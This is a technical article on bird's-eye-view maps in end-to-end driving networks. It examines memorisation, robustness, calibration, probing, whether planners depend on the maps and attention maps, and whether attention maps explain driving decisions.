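The last column shows that general regularities are enough for a network to make a rough guess at hidden road, but are almost useless for lane centre lines. Memory probably accounts for most of the difference between the two hidden columns. With the original division, the network even mapped hidden centre lines slightly better than visible ones, which would be very strange if it were working from the images. Memory can also reproduce mistakes in the ground truth. At one location the ground truth lacked some drivable area that the cameras showed, and the networks that had trained there left it out too.

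The same memory affects driving scores. On the shared scenes, the three planners with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when trained on separated areas, while a baseline without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. For DiffusionDrive, which lost the most, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within five metres in the same direction and 0.7 elsewhere. A BEV map makes this kind of memory visible, but a network can have it without producing a map. DrivoR has no map output and still lost 3.4 points, and training DiffusionDrive without the map task left its gap almost unchanged.

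When Löwens and colleagues removed all Pittsburgh drives from NAVSIM's training data, however, DrivoR's score did not drop on a benchmark that includes computer-rendered views from positions off the recorded path. They concluded that memory was an unlikely explanation for good driving scores. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and tested on recorded scenes, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. The two studies used different planners and tests, and Poh and colleagues leave open whether the drop would also appear on rendered scenes.

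Overlap between training and test scenes doesn't inflate every perception score. *BhopalMLS* (2026), a lidar dataset, compares scores on test scenes that overlap with its training scenes and test scenes that don't. Models scored 0.33 percentage points higher on the scenes without overlap when labeling 12 classes, and 0.08 points lower when labeling 21. The two groups come from different mixes of routes, which could hide a small effect. The task probably matters too, because these models label points that the scanner has measured and don't have to fill in hidden ground.

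### Fog, darkness and failed cameras

A map that is accurate in good conditions may be much less accurate in bad ones. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboBEV, a benchmark that alters nuScenes images to simulate eight problems, including fog, snow, darkness and failed cameras, each at three levels of severity. Most of the 33 models it covers detect objects, but one, the Cross-View Transformer, produces a vehicle map. In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on more mapping networks and added a repair module. The table gives vehicle IoU in per cent, averaged over the three severity levels.

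| Condition | Cross-View Transformer (Xie and colleagues) | Lift, Splat, Shoot (Zhuo and colleagues) | The same with repair | BEVFormer (Zhuo and colleagues) | The same with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 34.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| Fog | 24.7 | 9.9 | 28.4 | 25.3 | 38.9 |
| Snow | 17.7 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 38.9 |
| Darkness | 20.0 | 8.1 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 39.8 |
| Failed cameras | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 39.7 |

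The two studies set their severity levels differently, so the first column isn't directly comparable with the others. All the damage is synthetic, and the averages don't show whether vehicles vanished from the maps or appeared where there were none. Still, each unrepaired network lost between about 30% and 75% of its clean score.

To make the repair, Zhuo and colleagues use the previous moment's feature grid and the car's own motion to predict what the current grid should contain, then add whatever the damaged images seem to support. The repaired scores for Lift, Splat, Shoot are nearly the same in all four conditions, which suggests that the current images contribute little. This is consistent with another of their experiments, in which the prediction alone scored 26.7 and adding the current images raised the score to 29.0.

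In fog, the repaired map may look clean while mostly showing where things should be by now, based on the past. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that prediction from the past can't anticipate a car that suddenly drives into the scene, which is why they include the current images. A pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb poses the same problem, and vehicle IoU over a whole dataset gives almost no indication of how well the repaired map handles her.

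When a network uses more than one type of sensor, an accurate output may also depend mostly on one of them. Xie and colleagues tested BEVFusion, which detects objects using cameras and lidar. Its mean average precision was 0.685 with both. Blanking every camera lowered it only to 0.625, but limiting the lidar to a 90-degree sector in front lowered it to 0.079. Good detections from BEVFusion are therefore weak evidence that it uses its cameras well. Xie and colleagues left fog and snow out of their tests of combined systems because these conditions disturb lidar as well as cameras. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) corrupts the data from both sensors together, for instance by removing more lidar points at greater distances in fog and adding false points in snow.

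### Are the probabilities reliable?

Showing the probabilities behind the map would help only if they meant something. A network is well calibrated if, among the cells to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% turn out to be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the cells into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · | accuracy(*b*) − confidence(*b*) |,

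where *n*ᵦ is the number of cells in group *b* and *N* the total. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, compared five ways of estimating uncertainty on three datasets. For vehicle maps from Lift, Splat, Shoot on nuScenes, the error was 0.0089 with the standard training loss. It fell to 0.0030 with focal loss, which puts less weight on cells that the network already predicts confidently.

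Empty ground dominates this average too, so values this small can hide poor calibration on road users. Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated on 9,800 of the 10,000 cells in the earlier example. On the other 200, which contain all the road users, its confidence is 90% but it is right only 60% of the time. The calibration error over all the cells is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, which lies between the two measured values.

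Yu and colleagues also tested whether high uncertainty identifies the cells the network got wrong. With focal loss, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the wrong cells also flagged 19.7% of the correct ones. On a map of 10,000 cells, that is nearly 2,000 false alarms, too many for a warning to the driver. The uncertainty might still help an engineer decide which recordings to look at first.

Unfamiliar objects were much harder to detect. Yu and colleagues treated motorcycles as the unknown class and measured how well each method flagged their cells, using the area under the precision–recall curve. Perfect detection scores 1, while random flagging scores about the share of cells that contain motorcycles, which is very small. Without any examples of unfamiliar objects in training, no method exceeded 0.001 on nuScenes. When bicycles served as stand-ins during training, the best method with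 Lift, Splat, Shoot reached 0.335. With traffic cones, movable objects and motorcycles as the stand-ins and barriers as the unknown class, it reached 0.215. The method works better the more the stand-ins resemble the unknown object, but developers can't choose stand-ins to match an object they haven't anticipated.

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) gives each cell a set of possible classes, such as {road, pedestrian}, instead of a single class. It chooses the sets so that, with a probability of at least 1 − α, every cell detected along a path has its true class in its set. A reader can then see where the network is undecided. The guarantee covers new environments only if they come from the same distribution as those used to set up the method. The sets also draw on a fixed list of classes, so they still can't identify an object outside that list,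 such as the fallen ladder.

### Separating the map head from the features

The head that draws the map can miss information that the shared features contain. Most training cells are empty ground, so the head may learn to predict a pedestrian only when the evidence is very strong. The head can also add information that the features lack. If it has several layers, it can learn that people often stand near a van parked at a crossing, and correctly mark a pedestrian even when the features contain evidence only of the van and the crossing.

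A linear probe can help to tell these cases apart. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, a 2026 paper, traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who introduced it in 2016 to study image classifiers. The engineer freezes the whole network and trains only a very small classifier on its features. For one cell of the grid with feature vector *f*, the probe could be

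*p*(pedestrian) = σ(*w* · *f* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If this probe finds pedestrians that the map misses, in scenes that it didn't train on, the features held the information and the head failed to use it. If the probe fails too, the features may lack the information or may hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. If the map is right where the probe fails, the head may be guessing from context, or it may simply be better than the probe at decoding the features.

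The probe's test scenes should come from different streets than its training scenes, since otherwise remembered places could raise its score, as they can for the map. The score also needs a baseline. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a second probe on the network's raw input and subtract its score from the first probe's. The difference measures how much easier the network's processing has made the information to read.

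An experiment by Zhuo and colleagues suggests that the finished map loses information. They added noise to the images, then tried to repair Lift, Splat, Shoot at different stages. Repairing the feature grid gave a vehicle IoU of 31.6, while repairing the finished map gave 18.7. The grid apparently held information about vehicles that was missing from the map, though a larger representation also gives any repair module more data to use.

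Jeon and colleagues used their probes to test whether driving policies anticipate other vehicles' movements. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares, and the probe predicted which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Its predictions were better from the policies' internal features than from the raw input, but mostly for simple movements such as driving straight. In near-collisions, the probe could often predict the dangerous vehicle's future position only when it was too late. These policies receive object positions and map data instead of camera images, so their failures can't be due to poor vision. A camera-based network could place every vehicle correctly on its BEV map and still have the same weakness, because a map of current positions doesn't show where vehicles will go next.

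## Does the driving plan depend on what the map shows?

The way engineers connect a map to a planner largely determines whether the map can explain the plan. Suppose a network has correctly drawn the pedestrian at the crossing. An engineer erases her from the displayed map, leaves the camera images unchanged and runs the rest of the system again. The table shows how this affects the plan for four kinds of connection.

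| Connection | Examples | Effect of erasing her | What a correct map indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side output on shared features | PARA-Drive | None | The features probably held her, but the planner may have ignored them |
| Planner reads the queries behind the map | VAD, most of UniAD | None | The planner had access to vectors describing her, but may have ignored them |
| Planner scores paths on the predicted map | P3, MP3, ST-P3 | The planner may drive on | Her cells made driving on more costly |
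| Separate check compares the plan with the map | InterFuser, NEAT's red-light flag | The check no longer stops the car for her | The check could act on her, but the planner may have had other reasons |

### How the connections work

*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) gives a very clear example of a side output. Its encoder builds a grid of BEV features, and four modules read it in parallel. One draws the road map, one tracks road users and predicts their paths, one predicts which cells will be occupied, and one plans. The planner receives only the grid and data about the car itself, such as the navigation command, so changing the other three modules' outputs cannot affect the plan.

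VAD and UniAD connect their modules through queries. The network uses a query to collect information about a vehicle or a lane line and stores the result in a vector. A decoder turns this vector into a box or line on the screen, but the planner takes the vector itself as input, so erasing the box doesn't change what the planner receives. To remove a pedestrian from the planner's input, an engineer would have to change the vector, whose individual numbers have no labels.

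*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes task queries as the interfaces between all of UniAD's modules, but two finished outputs can also affect the plan. The motion-prediction module takes in the boxes of tracked objects along with their vectors, so moving a box could change the plan indirectly. After the planner has produced a path, an optimisation step shifts it away from cells that the network predicts will be occupied.

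P3 and ST-P3 plan on the network's predicted occupancy, according to Weng and colleagues, and MP3 adds a predicted road map. A planner of this type compares candidate paths by their cost. As a simplified example, suppose that it can either stop or drive on. Stopping has a fixed cost of 5 for the lost time, and driving on costs

*C* = 100 · *p*,

where *p* is the pedestrian score of the worst cell on the path. If the pedestrian's cell has a score of 0.9, driving on costs 90 and the planner stops. If the engineer sets the score to zero, driving on costs nothing and the car goes. Here the map really is part of the reason for the manoeuvre. It is the whole reason only if the planner has no second input, such as the feature grid or the car's speed.

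A separate check intervenes when the plan conflicts with the predicted scene, without changing the planner itself. Guan and colleagues describe InterFuser as combining interpretable sensor fusion with safety-oriented constraints. If a pedestrian is erased from the predicted scene, the check no longer brakes for them, but the car still stops if the plan already included stopping. Adding a pedestrian to an empty crossing in the predicted scene has a more certain effect, because the check would then stop a car that was about to drive on.

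A check can also make a plan worse if its map leaves something out. UniAD's optimisation step uses occupied cells but not road edges. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared plans with and without the step on nuScenes. The step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate at which paths ran into a kerb from 1.72% to 7.83%. Weng and colleagues instead found that removing the step lowered the collision rate, from 0.40% to 0.16%, and that the step often produced zigzag paths near groups of objects. The two groups measured collisions differently and used different trained versions of UniAD, which may explain the disagreement. In both studies the step moved the plan further from the recorded path.

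### Switching off the perception heads

Switching off PARA-Drive's perception heads while the car drives doesn't change the plan. This follows from the design, and Weng and colleagues give no before-and-after scores for it in the main paper. They propose running the heads only when someone needs a display or a safety check, or less often than the planner. A passenger could then see a map that is a second old, or no map at all, while the planner works normally. With the heads off, the network runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

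Removing a perception task from training is a separate question, which Weng and colleagues tested by training versions of the network with one task missing. In each version, the planner reads only the feature grid. The distance in the table is the average gap between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds.

| Training | Distance (m) | Collisions | Off the road | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
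| All tasks | 0.57 | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| No road map | 0.53 | 0.16% | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| No occupancy prediction | 0.82 | 0.64% | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| No motion prediction | 0.86 | 0.60% | 4.05% | 4.49% |

Learning to draw the road map made the planner better at keeping to its lane, although the planner never receives the map. This benefit does not appear in either of the usual measures, distance and collisions. Occupancy and motion prediction improved results on every measure.

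Weng and colleagues also tried giving the planner the finished road map in addition to the feature grid. The collision rate went from 0.13% to 0.12% and the distance from 0.53 to 0.56 metres, which is no clear change. They suggest that the grid already contained the map's useful information.

*MAP* (2025) reports a similar result for a baseline network with tracking, motion-prediction and occupancy modules. Disabling the modules' outputs made planning only marginally worse, and the paper suggests that the baseline failed to make good use of them. *Perception in Plan* (2025) likewise argues that extracting features from images is now fairly reliable and that the main difficulty is the interface between those features and the planner.

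### Planning without perception labels

If the planner doesn't need the finished map, it may not need the mapping task either. Li and Cui (2024), in *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested this by training SSR, the planner that compresses the feature grid into 16 vectors, without labels for objects, lanes or occupancy. Instead, the network learns to predict its feature grid at the next moment from the current features and its own planned path. Training corrects the prediction against the grid the network then computes from the real images.

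On nuScenes, SSR's plans were on average 0.75 metres from the recorded path, compared with 1.03 metres for UniAD. Its collision rate was 0.15%, compared with UniAD's 0.31%. In a closed-loop test on CARLA's Town05 Long routes, SSR had a driving score of 78.9. VAD scored 30.3, and the best of the other systems, which used lidar as well as cameras, scored 65.9.

These results show that a network can drive competitively on this benchmark without learning to draw a map, but they don't show that removing the perception tasks caused the improvement. For the closed-loop test, Li and Cui used the planning head of TCP, an earlier camera-based system that had scored 57.2 by itself, so part of SSR's lead over VAD probably comes from that head. The results also don't mean that SSR has no perception, since its features may well contain information about the pedestrian.

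*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison. It trained TransFuser, a planner with BEV-map and object-detection tasks, both with and without those tasks. On NAVSIM's extended score, which runs to 100, the planner reached 83.6 with the tasks and 82.6 without them. The paper then also trained the planner's features to match those of a large pretrained vision model. Across the several vision models it tried, scores ranged from 88.8 to 89.3 with the perception tasks and from 86.4 to 89.1 without them. Perception tasks seem to matter most when the rest of the training is weak, since with the right vision model the planner scored nearly as well without them.

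Closed-loop evidence is mixed. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* started from the PARA-Drive design and kept object detection, but dropped the other perception tasks because they brought no demonstrable gain in early driving tests. By contrast, NEAT drove much worse without map training, although it also lost its red-light flag. *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (2024) warns that planners without perception tasks often represent the scene inadequately, and proposes predicting future features as a remedy, much as Li and Cui do.

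### Driving with blank camera images

Li, Yu and colleagues tested more directly whether the planner uses the map, by damaging the network's visual input and comparing the effects on its map and its plan. They used a version of VAD whose planner receives ego status, and evaluated it open-loop on nuScenes. The table gives map accuracy as mean average precision out of 100.

| Change to the input | Distance (m) | Collisions | Kerb collisions | Map accuracy |
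|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% | 47.0 |
| Simulated rain | 0.45 | 0.29% | 2.89% | 13.0 |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71% | 2.83% | 47.0 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 | 3.08% | 7.01% | 47.0 |

Giving VAD blank images made its map fail completely but moved its average plan only nine centimetres further from the recording. The plan was more than three metres off when VAD was given a false speed, although the map was as good as before. In both cases, a person watching the map could have learned almost nothing from it about the quality of the plans.

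Li and colleagues conclude that ego status dominates this planner. The results with blank images support this conclusion better than the results with false speeds. A car travelling at half the speed should cover less ground in the next three seconds, so a large change in the plan is partly the correct response to the false speed. The score counts that change as an error because the recorded car was going faster. A better planner might still have detected the conflict between the images and the speed reading, but VAD apparently didn't.

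The blank images also did more harm than the average distance suggests. Collisions rose by about two thirds and kerb collisions by half. For the last planned position, three seconds ahead, the collision rate rose from 0.67% to 1.21%. VAD evidently uses its cameras in some scenes, but those scenes are too few to change the average much. The car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, and keeping its current speed and direction is often enough there.

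Results from a network without cameras confirm that a planner needs little information to score well on nuScenes. Li and colleagues trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on speed, acceleration, yaw angle (the car's heading) and the navigation command. Its plans were 0.35 metres from the recorded path on average, slightly closer than VAD's. Even a rule that continues straight at the current speed had an average error of only 0.83 metres.

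### What open-loop scores can hide

Defenders of the camera-based planners can argue that the test is at fault, because the car's speed in a recording already reflects what the human driver saw. At the crossing, the driver notices the pedestrian and brakes, and by the moment under test the car has slowed from 30 to 20 km/h. A network with blank images but the correct speed and deceleration can match the recording just by continuing to brake. In closed-loop driving, no human has braked beforehand. The speed results from the network's own earlier plans, so a planner that relies on it cannot detect the pedestrian.

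Even tests on recordings can reveal some of the hidden dependence if they use the right frames. Weng and colleagues selected 686 nuScenes frames in which the command was something other than to keep forward. They compared PARA-Drive with AD-MLP, another network that plans from the car's own state and past path. Over all frames, the two had similar collision rates, 0.17% for PARA-Drive and 0.20% for AD-MLP. In the selected frames, the rates were 0.14% for PARA-Drive and 0.94% for AD-MLP.

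Li and colleagues found something similar when they added a mapping task to a simple planner that used neither perception labels nor ego status. Collisions in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, while collisions in straight driving rose from 0.40% to 0.91%. Turns make up 13% of the data, so the overall collision rate rose. The apparent benefit of the mapping task therefore depends on how often the test car turns.

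Average distance is a particularly crude measure for this purpose. Guo, Chen and colleagues (*CADET*, 2026) removed road users that strongly influenced a planner but were physically irrelevant to it, and the standard open-loop scores changed by less than 0.1 metres.

The best test would be to corrupt the perception outputs while the network drives. In a small example from NEAT, holding the red-light flag at zero lowered the closed-loop driving score by about 19 points. Few comparable tests exist for the newer planners. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited to open-loop evaluation. The closed-loop studies of SSR and of the PARA-Drive design change what the network learns in training, so they don't show whether a trained network would drive differently if its map or object vectors failed on the road. Blanking VAD's map vectors halfway along a simulated route would answer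 that for VAD.

### Information that the colours don't show

Planners that score paths on a predicted map seem to avoid these difficulties, because the map lies on the decision path. The display can still mislead, because the planner uses the scores behind the colours. In the simplified example, the planner stops whenever the pedestrian score exceeds 0.05. With only two classes, the map shows a pedestrian only when that score exceeds 0.5. If the score is between these thresholds, the car stops even though the map shows empty road.

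So far the hidden number still measures the chance of a pedestrian, and stopping for a 45% chance of one is sensible. But joint training can give the number another meaning. Suppose the brake lights of the car ahead often come on just before a stop, and the map has no class for brake lights. The network can reduce its planning error by raising the pedestrian score on the road ahead from 0.01 to 0.06 whenever brake lights appear. Driving on now has a penalty of 6, so the planner stops. The map error hardly grows, because the cross-entropy of a road cell only rises from 0.01 to 0.06. The map on screen looks the same, but the planner is responding to brake lights through a layer labelled "pedestrian".

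Researchers call this leakage, and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then compute their answer from those predictions alone. This design is meant to let a person see the reasons for an answer in the concepts and correct the concepts by hand. But a continuous score can carry more information than whether a concept is present, and the later stage can learn to use that extra information. Correcting a concept by hand may then have unexpected effects, because it overwrites the extra information too.

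The experiments on PARA-Drive's design also suggest this, though Weng and colleagues ran them for another purpose. They disconnected the planner from the feature grid and instead gave it the output of a single module, either in finished form or as internal queries. Each entry gives the distance from the recorded path and the collision rate.

| Planner's input besides the command | Finished output | Internal queries |
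|---|---|---|
| Motion prediction | 1.10 m, 0.97% | 0.54 m, 0.14% |
| Road map | 1.59 m, 1.22% | 0.58 m, 0.20% |
| Occupancy | 3.26 m, 1.85% | 0.78 m, 0.38% |

The planner was 4.66 metres off and had a collision rate of 5.88% when given only the command, compared with 0.57 metres and 0.20% when given only the feature grid.

The road map has four classes: road boundary, lane divider, pedestrian crossing and drivable area. None describes other vehicles or the car's own speed. Yet the planner that read the road-map queries did almost exactly as well as the one that read the whole grid, so the queries very likely also carried information about speed, and perhaps about traffic. An engineer who looked at the lanes decoded from these queries would see only part of what the planner received.

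Even the finished road map may have carried information about the car's speed. One second ahead, the planner that used the map was off by 0.95 metres, compared with 2.83 metres with the command alone. An error that small requires an estimate of the car's speed accurate to about one metre per second. Leakage isn't the only explanation, because the layout of a road gives some hint of the usual speed, and a network may also recognise a street from its training data. But the map gives a likelihood for each class rather than a yes or no, and those values could encode extra information.

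Rounding would help distinguish these explanations. An engineer could replace every score with 1 for the most likely class and 0 for the rest, so that the planner receives exactly what the display shows, and then compare the plans made with and without rounding. If the plans are the same, the drawn map was enough. If they differ, the planner had been using information in the scores that the display doesn't show, which could be ordinary uncertainty or leakage. Rounding the scores permanently would make the planner's input match the display, but it would also remove the information the planner needs to be cautious when there is only a 45% chance that a pedestrian is present.

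### Enforcing stated facts

In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of giving a planner readable information. Their planner, Drive-JEPA, proposes 32 paths and picks the one it scores highest. They kept its parameters fixed. A vision-language model, a network that takes in images and writes text, produced a fact sheet for each scene, including the state of the traffic light, the distance to its stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the free distance before the first required stop.

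In the first arrangement, two learned components took the facts as an additional input. One re-ranked the planner's 32 paths, and the other was a retrained version of the planner's output head. In the second, a fixed rule removed any path that contradicted the facts, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light. The planner then chose the highest-ranked remaining path, or kept its original choice if none remained.

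Jain and colleagues scored the results on navhard, a difficult part of NAVSIM with a maximum score of 100. Navhard also tests the planner from simulated positions that earlier plans could have led to, which makes it closer to closed-loop driving than a plain recording is.

| Use of the facts | Without facts | With the model's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the re-ranker | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Input to the retrained head | 40.8 | 39.4 |
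| Rule that strikes out paths | 41.2 | 43.6 |

Removing the re-ranker's facts changed its choice in more than a third of the frames, so it did use them. But its chosen path agreed with the fact sheet only about half the time, and its score did not improve. A planner can thus depend on readable information without responding to it appropriately. The same could happen with a map. Erasing the pedestrian might change the plan, even if the car would have hit her under the plan made when she was on the map. Jain and colleagues caution that both learned components were weak, since they scored below the untouched planner even without the facts, and that a better design might benefit from the facts.

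The rule gained 2.4 points, but the facts may not be responsible, because a rule that often shortens or replaces paths might help simply by making the car more cautious. Jain and colleagues therefore ran two controls. When they shuffled in facts from other scenes, the rule scored 3.5 points lower than with the right ones. The second control changed the same frames to the planner's next-best path without using any facts. With the model's own facts, the rule scored 2.0 points higher than this control, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.1 to 4.2, includes zero. With exact facts taken from maps and annotations, the rule scored 45.6, which was 3.6 points higher than its own control (95% interval 1.7 to 5.6). True facts can evidently improve the driving, but the benefit of the model's own facts remains uncertain.

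Many of those facts were wrong. On real images the model missed about a third of the red lights, and in one scene in five it described the road as clear where the car had to stop. The rule changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated reason in only 40% of them. Still, a person could look up and check the reason for every change, which neither learned component allowed. When a fact is missing from the sheet, such as the presence of a pedestrian, the rule does nothing and there is no reason to check.

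More accurate facts did not automatically lead to better driving, either. Another round of training made the model's facts about traffic lights, stop lines and distant vehicles more accurate, but the rule's gain on navhard fell from 2.4 points to 1.2. Jain and colleagues also built a stronger system around the same planner, adding a new path scorer and a component that keeps successive plans consistent. Neither addition uses the facts, and together they raised the score from 41.2 to 51.8. Limiting the travel distance to what the facts allowed then added 0.3 points on navhard but lowered the score on NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes by 2.0.

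On those ordinary scenes, the limit raised scores by 3.7 points in the 344 scenes where the original planner would have failed and lowered them by 2.1 points in the rest. In the scenes where it helped, facts shuffled in from other scenes helped about as much as the correct ones, although the intervals are wide. The benefit may have come from stopping earlier, regardless of the reason given in the fact sheet.

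## Do attention maps show what caused a driving decision?

In most designs, the network multiplies its features by the attention weights before it computes the plan. Setting a pedestrian's attention weight to zero therefore changes the planner's input, while erasing her from a displayed bird's-eye-view map may change nothing. But a large attention weight doesn't show that she caused the car to brake. The plan may barely respond to that part of the input, and something with a smaller weight may have affected it more.

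Driving papers often don't discuss this gap. *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020), for example, presents its attention weights as a way to understand which part of the image was most important. Whether that is justified depends partly on what the weights apply to.

### What the weights cover

The simplest attention maps cover locations in a camera image. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer from a single front camera. Its encoder turns each frame into a grid of 10 by 20 feature vectors, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame, gives each vector a weight. NEAT adds its weighted vectors together, but this network joins all 200 end to end, which preserves each vector's location for later layers.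 Cultrera and colleagues instead weight 48 overlapping boxes, some as large as half the image, with a separate attention layer for each navigation command. Because the boxes overlap more in the middle of the image than at its edges, a picture that added up their weights would be brighter in the middle even if every box had the same weight.

One image region can also contain several possible reasons for a decision. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Reason induced visual attention for explainable autonomous driving*, give the example of a car that cannot turn left. The bright region of the attention map contains both other vehicles and a double solid line, and either would rule out the turn. They propose a network that generates its reasons as text, with a separate attention map for each word, and simple rules that derive the driving decision from those reasons. The decision then depends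 on the stated reasons, although the network may still have inferred the solid line from something else in the image, such as the type of road.

PlanT (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022), a planner for the CARLA simulator, avoids this ambiguity by weighting whole objects, so its attention map is a ranking of objects. It describes each nearby vehicle with six numbers for its position, size, orientation and speed, and describes the next two stretches of the route in much the same way. A transformer turns these descriptions into vectors and uses attention to gather information from them into one extra vector. A decoder then computes four waypoints from that vector.

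Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, worked with a planner from the driverless-car company Waymo. Its input is a top-down drawing of the scene, with separate layers for the road, traffic lights, road users and route. Ordinary attention highlighted almost everything that might matter, and the predicted paths became less accurate. Kim and Bansal therefore made the network sum the weighted features of all 2,500 grid cells into a single vector. Since one vector can't hold everything, training favours weights that concentrate on a few cells. The road layout was too hard to compress this way, so the planner also receives it directly.

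*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) describes TransFuser as a network that uses transformers to fuse a front camera image with a top-down lidar grid. Some of its attention weights link an image patch to a lidar cell. These weights show information passing between the sensors, at least one step before the network produces a plan.

All five networks have inputs that can affect the output without going through the weights on display:

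| What the weights cover | Example | Another route to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Locations in an image | Kim and Canny | Memory of earlier frames |
| Boxes in an image | Cultrera and colleagues | Navigation command |
| Cells of a top-down drawing | Kim and Bansal | Road layout |
| Camera patches and lidar cells | TransFuser | Target point on the route |
| Vehicles and route segments | PlanT | Traffic-light state, target point |

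When PlanT stops at a red light on an empty road, its attention map of objects cannot show the light as the cause, because the light's state goes directly to the decoder. The attention weights must still add up to 1, so some object or stretch of road will be brightest on the map even if none of them affected the decision.

### Why a large weight is not a large influence

Suppose a network computes its braking from three image patches. The second column of numbers below gives the braking, in metres per second squared, that each patch would produce if it had all the weight. The numbers are invented.

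| Patch | Attention weight | Effect at full weight | Contribution to braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing stripes | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Pedestrian | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The stripes are by far the brightest patch on the attention map, but the pedestrian contributes 0.40 of the total braking of 0.47, or 85%. The map shows only the first column of numbers. To find the contributions, an engineer would also need the effects, which depend on the feature vectors and everything the network does with them later.

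Even in a network this simple, the influence of a patch depends on what replaces it. If the engineer sets the stripes' features to zero and leaves the weights alone, braking falls by 0.07. If the engineer instead removes the stripes before the softmax, the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. The pedestrian then has a weight of 0.67 and the sky 0.33, and braking rises from 0.47 to 1.33. Removing the brightest patch almost triples the braking because the stripes had been reducing the pedestrian's weight.

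The location of a bright patch can also be misleading, because deep features contain information from elsewhere in the image. In Kim and Canny's network, the filter sizes imply that each feature vector can contain information from a square of about 61 by 61 pixels, in an image of 80 by 160. The heat map shows the same vector as a blurred square of 8 by 8, so a spot on the kerb could be bright because of a pedestrian 25 pixels away.

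Kim and Bansal gave their attention layer a wide view so that it could respond to situations like a person running towards a crossing. The predicted paths improved, but the attention weights tended to fall on the space between objects. Someone reading the map has to guess which nearby object a bright patch of empty ground represents.

### One picture from many layers and heads

A transformer has several layers, and each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own weights. *Supplementary Material for PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest version of PlanT has eight layers with eight heads each, so a single scene produces 64 sets of weights for the vector that leads to the waypoints. Renz and colleagues add up all 64 sets to rank the vehicles.

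Averaging attention heads into one map can hide which head matters, as an invented example with four heads shows. The first head gives a braking car ahead a weight of 0.90 and a parked lorry 0.05. The other three each give the car 0.10 and the lorry 0.60. The lorry averages 0.46 and the car 0.30, so the combined map highlights the lorry. A map of the largest weight from any head would highlight the car. If later layers compute the braking from the first head's output alone, the averaged map points to the wrong vehicle, but the weights alone don't show which heads matter.

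Adding up attention weights across layers causes another problem. After the first layer, the lorry's vector also contains information from other objects. Suppose 80% of its content came from the braking car, and the planning vector gives the lorry a weight of 0.7 in the second layer. The sum attributes all 0.7 to the lorry, although 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 came from the car. Multiplying the weights through the layers, a method called attention rollout, would account for this, but it still wouldn't measure how strongly each vector affects the plan.

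Showing each layer's attention weights separately preserves more information than merging them. *Planning Transformer* (2024), which studies agents trained by reinforcement learning rather than driving networks, draws the weights of three layers in red, green and blue. It suggests that the agent treats the middle of its planned path as an immediate goal at a lower level, while the final goal guides it at a higher level. A merged map would have hidden that difference, but the interpretation is tentative and is based only on the weights.

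### The dispute over attention as explanation

The main debate about attention took place among language-model researchers in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace trained recurrent networks with attention on tasks such as classifying reviews as positive or negative. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: the gradient of the output and the change in the output when they removed the word. The attention weights often agreed only weakly with these measures. For individual texts, they then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged, and they frequently found some.

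The weak agreement is evidence that ranking inputs by attention can give a different order than ranking them by influence. The alternative weights show that the output often doesn't depend on one particular pattern of attention, so it's hard to call that pattern the reason for the output.

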